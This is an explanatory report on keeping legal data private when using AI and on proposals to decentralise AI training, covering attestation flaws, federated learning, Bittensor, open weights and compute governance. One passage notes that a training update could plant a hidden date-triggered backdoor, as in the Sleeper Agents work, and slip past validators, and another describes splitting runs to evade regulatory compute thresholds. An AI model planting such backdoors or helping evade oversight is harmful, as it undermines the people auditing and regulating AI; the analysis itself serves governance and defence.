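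Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a software flaw in Apple's system. The program that sets up a server did not check where it was unpacking files, so an attacker who supplied a malicious archive could plant a settings file that sent the server's activity logs elsewhere. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the logs included details such as which app had made a request and how long the prompt was. The published account does not report that they contained the prompts themselves. The attestation covered the approved software but not the planted file, so an altered server would have looked identical to a clean one.

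Apple fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $150,000. The researcher had tested the flaw only in a simulated server that Apple provides for such tests. Outsiders would have had much more trouble finding the flaw if Apple had kept its software secret, so the case supports publishing the software even though it counts against the system's security.

A genuine attestation is also of little use if the data goes to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented an attack in which the user checks a legitimate server but encrypts the data for a malicious one. The weakness affected Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. *TEE Anchor* (2026), by contrast, suggests that a well-designed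 connection would fail only if the attacker first extracted a secret key, though physical attacks can extract such keys.

Protected hardware is still useful against many intruders. Someone who breaks into an ordinary server can read its prompts, but an intruder on a properly protected server also needs one of these attacks. The hardware is much less dependable against the operator, who has the access that most of the attacks require. The firm also has to confirm that the protection is switched on, since the server in the Phala incident lacked the company's full safeguards. The firm's software should refuse to send a contract unless the attestation is valid and lists up-to-date firmware.

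How much the protection slows a server depends on how well engineers configure it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server running models with the protection on and off. Protection reduced the amount of text the server could produce by 1–3% when it was well configured, and by 30–40% with standard software. At a 35% loss, a provider needs about 54% more machines for the same work. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from a low figure, and they measured speed but not security. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests on an older Nvidia chip took roughly 21–30% longer with protection on.

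The protection barely slows the calculations. Most of the delay comes from encrypting the commands and data that pass between chips. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a step that sent 181 separate commands to the GPU took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When they bundled the commands, the step took only 4% longer with protection on.

### A model in the firm's office

To run an open-weight model itself, the firm needs hardware with enough memory. A common form of compression stores each weight in half a byte, so a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes up 500. The machine also needs memory for the conversations in progress.

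A workstation with a 96-gigabyte graphics card can run the smaller model, and cost roughly $15,000 in 2025. The trillion-weight model needs something like a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, at around half a million dollars. The firm should get current quotes, because demand for AI hardware has grown since 2025.

Many of the best open-weight models are too large for a workstation. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a single high-end gaming card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The law firm can compare the hosted and local assistants on its 200 test clauses. Suppose the hosted assistant misses 20 problems and the local one misses 30, and a lawyer needs an extra hour per contract to make up for the extra misses. At $200 an hour, reviewing 50 sensitive contracts a year would cost another $10,000.

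The firm also takes over the work that a provider's security staff would have done:

- Download the model from its developer, and compare the file's hash with the published one.
- Install security updates for the program that runs the model.
- Require a login, and block access from outside the office.
- Stop the server from opening connections to the internet, so that infected software cannot send prompts out.
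- Delete old logs, and keep lawyers from reading the prompts of teams they do not belong to.

Most of the cost of running the system in-house is likely to be staff time. Two workstations, so that one broken card does not stop the work, cost $10,000 a year if they last three years. An engineer who costs $150,000 a year and spends a third of their time on the system adds $50,000. The total is the $60,000 a year used in the earlier breach calculation. A firm that does not pay for the engineer's time may be less safe than it was with the provider.

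### The options side by side

| Option | Who can read the data | Extra cost | Quality | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | The provider's systems, and sometimes its staff | Little or none | Unchanged | Someone copies prompts as they arrive, or the provider stores them anyway | Usually it doesn't, though baited prompts may catch it |
| Removing secrets | The provider, except for what the firm removed | Software and checking time | Worse if the answer depends on missing details | The software misses a name, or the context reveals the client | A lawyer finds it in a spot check |
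| Protected hardware | Only the approved software, unless an attack succeeds | 1–3% more computing if well configured, much more if not | Unchanged for the same model, but the choice of models may be smaller | The server has a known flaw, or an attacker forges an attestation | A missing attestation stops the request, but a forged one looks normal |
| The firm's own machine | The firm's staff, and anyone who breaks in | About $60,000 a year in the example | Probably six months or more behind on a workstation | The firm leaves the server open or forgets an update | Only in logs that someone at the firm has to read |

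The firm can combine some of these options. Removing the names from a contract before sending it to a zero-retention service protects the names even if the provider breaks its promise not to keep the data.

### Sorting the firm's documents

The law firm does not need the same protection for everything. For court rulings, statutes and other public texts, it should use the best hosted assistant on ordinary business terms, because the texts aren't secret and a weaker model would make the work worse. Lawyers should still keep the client's name out of their questions, because a question can reveal what the client is planning.

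Routine leases and supplier contracts can go to a hosted assistant with zero data retention after software has removed the names and prices. A leak would be embarrassing but rarely disastrous, and there are too many of these documents for a lawyer to check each one.

The takeover contract should stay on the firm's own machine. Its context can identify the client even with the names removed, and a single leak could cost the firm millions. Takeovers are rare enough for a workstation to handle, and a somewhat weaker model is acceptable because a lawyer will read every clause. If the local model misses too many problems, the firm's next choice should be protected hardware in a large, well-guarded data centre, provided the client agrees.

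Files from criminal cases should stay in the office too, so a government that wants them has to ask the firm itself, whose lawyers can object.

This sorting works only if lawyers follow it even when they are busy. The document system could use the local model by default for anything from a case marked confidential, so that a lawyer would have to deliberately choose to send it elsewhere.

### Training on data that stays where it is

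Federated learning is meant to let several organisations train a model together without pooling their records, which none of the options above does. A central server sends the current model to each device or organisation, which trains it on its own data and returns only the changed weights. The server combines these into a new model and repeats the process. Saif and colleagues describe it as a way for hospitals and banks to learn from one another's data.

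The usual method is federated averaging. If device k trains on nₖ examples and ends with weights wₖ, and all the devices together have n examples, the new weights are

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ.

A device with more examples therefore has more influence. Suppose three phones train a model with a single weight, which starts at 0.50.

| Phone | Examples | Weight after training | Change | Examples × change | Number sent with masks |
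|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 10 | 267 |
| B | 300 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −30 | 11 |
| C | 600 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 120 | −178 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 100 | 100 |

The new weight is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60. The server gets the same result by adding the weighted average change, 100 / 1,000 = 0.10, to the old weight, since 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60.

The data stays on the phones, but the model changes they send to the server can reveal it. For example, a small model might predict a number from a contract's price x₁, in millions of dollars, and its length x₂, in months, by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. In one training step on one contract, w₁ changes by c × x₁, w₂ by c × x₂ and b by c, where c depends on the size of the error. If a phone sends changes of 0.08, 0.036 and 0.002, the server can divide the first two by the third and get 40 and 18, which reveals that the contract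 was for $40 million over 18 months. Training on many examples makes the data harder to recover exactly, and larger models take more work to attack, but in 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han recovered images and text from the changes that real models produce.

Secure aggregation reveals only the total of the phones' contributions. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, or mask, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. In the example, A and B share 47, A and C share 210, and B and C share 88. Phone A sends 10 + 47 + 210 = 267, B sends −30 − 47 + 88 = 11, and C sends 120 − 210 − 88 = −178. Each number looks random by itself, but the masks cancel and the total is still 100. Real systems also need a way to remove the masks of a phone that loses its connection halfway through.

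If the server's operator controls phones A and B, it can subtract their contributions from the total and learn C's, so the method needs many honest participants. The finished model may also memorise rare examples, though differential privacy can limit this. Because the server can't inspect individual contributions, it is harder to detect a participant who deliberately sends harmful ones. Saif and colleagues add that heavy communication slows training, and that results get worse when participants have very different data.

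Federated learning could help 50 law firms train a small model to spot risky clauses without showing each other their contracts. It would not protect the takeover contract when a lawyer uses a hosted model to review it.

### Private data in the same few data centres

A provider can make its users' data much safer without giving up any power over the service. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2026 that some of Private Cloud Compute's work would run on Google's cloud, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Google also helped to build the models. If the protection works, neither Apple nor Google can read users' requests. But Apple still has complete control of the software, and its devices will not use any version it has not approved. An outage in Google's cloud could interrupt the service, and Apple could change how the model answers.

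Zero retention and removing secrets also leave the hosted model and its hardware with the same companies. Federated learning keeps the data scattered, but whoever runs the central server usually chooses the model and decides who may use the trained version.

Physical attacks may strengthen the large operators. Chuang and colleagues describe a move towards proving that a machine is in a secure data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation. Both are sensible security measures, but Google can pass either test far more easily than someone renting out a server from a garage.

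Only the machine in the law firm's office takes away the provider's control of the model as well as its access to the data.

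## Judging proposals to spread AI development more widely

A law firm that runs AI on a machine in its own office still uses a model that somebody else trained and a chip that somebody else designed. Critics of centralised AI have proposed several ways to spread model training and chip design more widely too. A proposal can spread compute, data, control or profit, but rarely all four.

| Proposal | What it spreads | What stays concentrated |
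|---|---|---|
| One company trains a model at many sites | Buildings and their demand for electricity | Compute, control and profit |
| Many owners train a model together over the internet | Some compute, and sometimes profit | Chip supply, and usually the power to admit participants |
| A blockchain pays people for AI work | Payment for the work | Ownership of the tokens, and perhaps control of the software |
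| A developer releases open weights | Copies of the model, and control of each copy | Training, and the decision to release the next version |
| Governments pay for compute | Access to chips for researchers and small firms | Chip supply, and the power to allocate time |
| Competition and switching rules | Customers' ability to leave | Most existing ownership |

Federated learning is the main proposal for training on data that stays with its owners.

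### Why training needs fast links

To train a model on many machines, a developer usually gives each machine a copy of the model and a different share of the text. After each batch, the machines average their calculated changes to the weights, and every copy applies the average. No machine can start the next batch until this exchange is over. Inside a data centre, the whole step can take less than a second.

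Training over the internet would take far longer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and needed about 235,000 updates. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, exchanging the data for each update would take about eight days, and the full training run would take about 5,000 years.

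Low-communication methods let the machines work alone between exchanges. With DiLoCo, published in 2023, each machine can make up to 500 updates to its own copy of the model before the machines average their results. Machines can also send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits. Each machine keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later messages, so small changes that repeatedly point in the same direction add up and are eventually sent.

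These savings multiply. One recent project exchanged updates once every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, which reduced traffic by a factor of about 4,400. The same reduction would cut DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 years of communication to a little over one year.

However, the copies drift apart while they train separately, so averaging them gives a slightly worse model. According to Epoch AI, going from one group of machines to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 groups, the developer would need about six times as much compute for the same quality.

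### One owner or many

The same methods help two very different kinds of developer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" if a community supplies the compute with no central organisation coordinating it.

Distributed training mostly helps the largest companies. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and a company that cannot get enough electricity in one place can use several. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build larger single sites first. One company would still decide what to train across those sites and who could use the model.

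Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to stay ahead even if decentralised training improves, because they can adopt any useful method themselves and still have far more chips.

### What the public runs achieved

Training a model takes about six operations per weight per token, according to a common rule of thumb. The table uses this rule to estimate the computation for three training runs carried out over the internet. It compares them with the largest training run known to Epoch AI, Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

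| Run | Who could take part | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience (2025) | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Anyone with eight or more B200 chips | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Anyone, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/19,000 |

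The best results on model quality come from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*. Most of them work for Covenant AI, which organised the run. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing among four answers. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, such as one on choosing a sensible continuation, where it scored 80.6% against 84.3%.

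That is an impressive result for machines that joined and left over ordinary internet connections. The machines spent only 70 seconds exchanging updates for every 20 minutes of training. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so Covenant-72B had roughly matched a model that was almost three years old.

The run was also open only to those who could buy or rent a server with eight B200s, which costs around half a million dollars. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with at most 20 in each round.

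Pluralis-8B came closer to the idea of ordinary people pooling their computers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Pluralis Research, divided the model into seven stages and gave each machine one stage. A separate program sent each batch of text through one machine per stage. If a machine disappeared, the program used another with the same stage. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times in total. The system produced 63% as much training per unit of compute as a conventional cluster of H100s, so it needed about 60% more compute for the same work.

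No contributor to the Pluralis run needed the full weights, which could let a community sell access to a model that none of its members can copy. But Pluralis's own servers saved the training progress, so the company itself can probably copy the model.

Both runs had some central control. A Pluralis service called the Authorizer admitted each machine and assigned it to a stage. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage, and a validator chose which updates to use. An outage at Cloudflare could therefore have stopped Covenant's run, even though its chips belonged to many owners.

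Other designs are at an earlier stage. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a way to train each block of a model separately, so that a worker needs only a few gigabytes of memory. The results came close to those of ordinary training on a small text test, but most of the experiments ran on a single machine or in one place. Toth and Oprisa both work for the company developing the system.

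### What the tokens pay for

People who lend servers worth half a million dollars usually want to be paid. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays in its own token, TAO. Bittensor is divided into markets called subnets, each for one kind of AI work. In the period with detailed measurements, 41% of a subnet's new tokens went to the "miners" who did the work, 41% to the validators who scored it and 18% to the subnet's creator.

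Checking the work is difficult because a miner could copy someone else's update or send rubbish. For Covenant-72B, the validator measured the model's error on a little text before and after applying an update. It did this both for text assigned to the miner and for other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the miner received a negative score because it probably hadn't trained on its assigned text. Before combining the updates, the system scaled them so that an unusually large one could not dominate.

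Those checks can catch laziness but may miss sabotage, because an update that planted a hidden behaviour, like the date-triggered flaws described in *Sleeper Agents*, could still reduce the error on ordinary text.

Validators' votes count in proportion to their stake, the tokens they or their backers have locked up. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured who held that stake, using records of 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority.

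Rewards also followed wealth more closely than quality, which is a serious weakness in a network meant to pay for good work. Among miners, reward had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake but only about 0.1 to 0.3 with quality score.

Stake looks less concentrated on the index used earlier for chips. The average subnet scored 1,377, and the median scored 886. By this measure, stake in an average subnet was about as concentrated as ownership of the world's AI compute. A subnet can have a moderate index even when a tiny minority of wallets holds much of the stake, if that minority contains a dozen wallets of similar size.

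One person can own many wallets, though, and one wallet can hold tokens for many people. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), which compares two tokens unrelated to AI, found that an apparent sixfold gap in ownership concentration came from how much of its own supply each project held. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, a rival decentralised AI company, and their data ends just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Someone without a stake in either network should repeat the measurement on current records.

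Control of the software may be more concentrated than ownership of the tokens. Three people manage Bittensor's network upgrades. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling all three, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also said Steeves had cut off Covenant's token payments and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. The price of Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% within two hours.

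Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments and had sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. But The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that he did not answer the claim about the three people who manage upgrades. A buyer can't settle the dispute from outside, but can ask who is able to change any such network's software, and whether one person has ever done it alone.

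Mainstream developers have so far shown little interest in decentralised training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academics and some employees of blockchain firms, found that projects had mostly tried to show that such training was possible, and called for direct comparisons of cost with centralised services. Token payments make that comparison harder, because a network can look cheap while it pays for most of the work in new tokens. A fair comparison would add the market value of those tokens to the price customers pay.

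### Open weights and the hubs that distribute them

Open-weight release has spread control of AI much further than these networks have. One developer pays to train a model, and thousands of organisations can then run it without asking permission. The best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. But this depends on a few developers continuing to give away models that are expensive to train.

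Many of those copies also come from one company's website, Hugging Face, which hosts models and data from many developers. If it went offline, copies already downloaded would keep working, so an outage would do much less damage than one at a hosted chatbot. A break-in could be worse than an outage. In 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that intruders might have obtained secrets users had stored on Spaces, its service for running small AI applications.

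An intruder who could replace a popular model file might reach thousands of organisations at once. Some older file formats can run a program on the user's computer when the model loads. The law firm should choose a format that contains only data, such as safetensors, and compare the file's hash with one published on the developer's own website. A hash on the hub offers less protection, because the intruder might replace that too. A university or national library could also keep copies of important models, so that no company's website is the only source.

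### Compute that governments pay for

Public compute lets researchers train models without a hyperscaler's permission. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. That is only about 0.03% of the world's AI compute and about 0.3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Isambard-AI could still supply far more computation than the training runs over the internet have used. If it spent 100 days on one model at 40% of its peak speed, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 40 times as many as Covenant-72B needed. But many research projects share the machine, so no single project is likely to get all of it for that long.

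In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights that they had trained on 15 trillion tokens with a public national supercomputer. By the rule of thumb, training it took about 13 times as much computation as training Covenant-72B. For a government that wants an independent model soon, paying for a public data centre looks more practical than relying on volunteers.

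Officials or academic committees decide who gets time on public compute, and a government could exclude its critics. Publishing the allocation rules and reserving some time for a lottery among qualified applicants would limit favouritism. Public data centres also use chips from the same few suppliers as private ones, so they do not reduce dependence on Nvidia or TSMC.

### Competition and switching rules

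Competition authorities can stop a company from buying a rival or an important supplier. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it and European regulators objected.

Regulators have had less success with partnerships. In 2024 and 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff, and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. It blocked none of them. In four of the five cases, it decided the deal did not qualify for a merger investigation. A cloud company can therefore become a developer's main investor and supplier without buying enough control to trigger a review. Regulators could partly close that gap by requiring companies to report exclusive compute deals above a certain size.

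Switching rules are meant to make it easier for existing customers to leave. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, cloud customers need to give no more than two months' notice and can then normally move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers cannot charge them for switching.

Removing those charges may change little for a small customer. Suppose the law firm has ten terabytes of documents and its cloud provider charges 9 cents per gigabyte to move them. The rule would save the firm $900, but retraining its staff on a new assistant would cost $80,000. A developer with ten petabytes of training data would save $900,000 at the same rate, but might still have to rewrite software for different chips. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched each year. If the EU rules work, the share of customers who switch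 should rise faster in the EU than in similar countries without such rules.

Data portability has a similar limit. EU law lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company in a form that other software can read, and the main chatbots let users export past conversations. But a list of old chats doesn't make a rival assistant behave like the old one. The law firm could test this by exporting one lawyer's history and instructions, loading them into a competitor's product and running the 200 test clauses. It should delete the exported file afterwards, because the file is another copy of everything the lawyer pasted in.

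### The case for keeping compute concentrated

The strongest objection to these proposals is that concentration makes AI easier for governments to regulate. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that compute is unusually easy to govern. A large data centre is hard to hide, and its owner can refuse to serve a customer. Officials can count chips and operations, which they can't do with ideas. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

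A regulator can set a threshold for training compute and require developers who exceed it to test their models for dangerous abilities. The EU already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If a test shows that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer can keep it private or withdraw it.

Wide distribution weakens each step. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a large run among several cloud companies so that none sees enough to report it. For example, a developer could split a run of twice the EU threshold among four clouds, each performing 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Low-communication methods make this easier because the parts rarely need to contact one another. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes.

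Once many independent machines hold a model, nobody can recall it. This is already true of models released with open weights, but running a very large one for many users still requires a data centre, which a government can find. A network that ran the model across thousands of private machines could remove that check. The American government stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026 by sending one letter, but a fully decentralised network would have no operator to receive one.

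The objection is strong because supporters and critics agree on the facts. If no government can censor a network, no government can stop a terrorist from using it. If a single disaster could kill millions of people, many good models run by careful people would not make up for one dangerous model that anyone could use.

### How soon the objection applies

One reply is that decentralised training is still too small to threaten this kind of regulation. Training Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute set by the EU threshold. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports the researcher Ege Erdil's view that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible, though it might be possible across many small data centres.

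Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology but doubts that these networks can gather enough chips. The computation used in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B used at most about twice as much computation as the largest decentralised run of 2025, well below the trend.

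A network that pays its participants can gather far more computing power than one that relies on volunteers. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to study proteins, was the largest project of its kind. A network with its peak speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than Grok 4 needed. A regulator should therefore monitor a network's revenue more closely than its number of participants.

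Even a large network would need chips, so export controls would still matter, as Kryś and colleagues emphasise. Current networks also have people a regulator can contact, such as whoever runs the Authorizer or the validator. The law could make those people responsible for testing a model that crosses the threshold. That would stop working if a network no longer needed them, which some developers have stated as a goal.

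Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power. An agency that can see and stop any large training run needs oversight from courts and legislators. These risks don't rule out monitoring, but a regulator should collect only what it needs, such as the size of a run and the customer's identity, and not the data or prompts.

### Decentralisation within limits

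Some supporters of decentralisation want to build the limits into the network. Goertzel proposes splitting the most valuable part of a system, the part that chooses each step of its reasoning, into encrypted pieces on many machines. The machines would compute the next step together without any of them having access to the whole, so a thief who copied one machine would get very little.

Goertzel concedes that an authorised user could still ask for something harmful, that someone might imitate the system by studying its answers, and that the network would be weakest in its early days. The protection also fails if one person can pose as many participants. Goertzel is building the network he recommends, and its design is a first draft that nobody has tested at scale.

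Another approach is to spread the checking and leave the compute where it is. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software, AI models and human experts examine a model's reasoning and vote on whether it is sound, with votes weighted by stake. It proves that, under its assumptions, the result is reliable even if 30% of participants are malicious. But if stake were as concentrated as in Bittensor, a few wallets could exceed that limit. Public bodies could avoid this problem by choosing auditors for their expertise and giving each auditor one vote.

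In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers rejects handing AI to self-governing communities because nobody has explained who belongs to them, who would pay for the compute or how they would stop an organised minority from taking over. He prefers the arrangements that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting fisheries and irrigation systems. Near Valencia, for example, farmers manage their own canals, and a water court that has met every Thursday for centuries settles their disputes.

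Applied to AI, this means cancer specialists would set rules for AI in cancer care, and insurers could charge more to clinics that ignored them. Governments would handle the few problems that no profession can, such as protecting the weights of frontier models and setting thresholds for dangerous abilities. Belshaw calls this "bounded decentralisation" in *The concentration of power in AI labs*.

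It is the most persuasive of these proposals because it doesn't require anyone to match OpenAI's compute. Chalmers admits that a handful of companies would still produce the frontier models. A profession might also use safety rules to protect its members' jobs. For example, an association of lawyers might ban AI contract review even if the AI made fewer mistakes than junior lawyers do. Professions should therefore have to publish the evidence for their rules, and clients and rival professions should be able to challenge them.

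For the law firm, such a rule could be modest. Its professional body might require any AI assistant used on confidential contracts to pass a shared test of several thousand clauses each year, and might publish the results for each product. A profession that buys thousands of subscriptions could probably persuade a large developer to take that test, though no single firm could.
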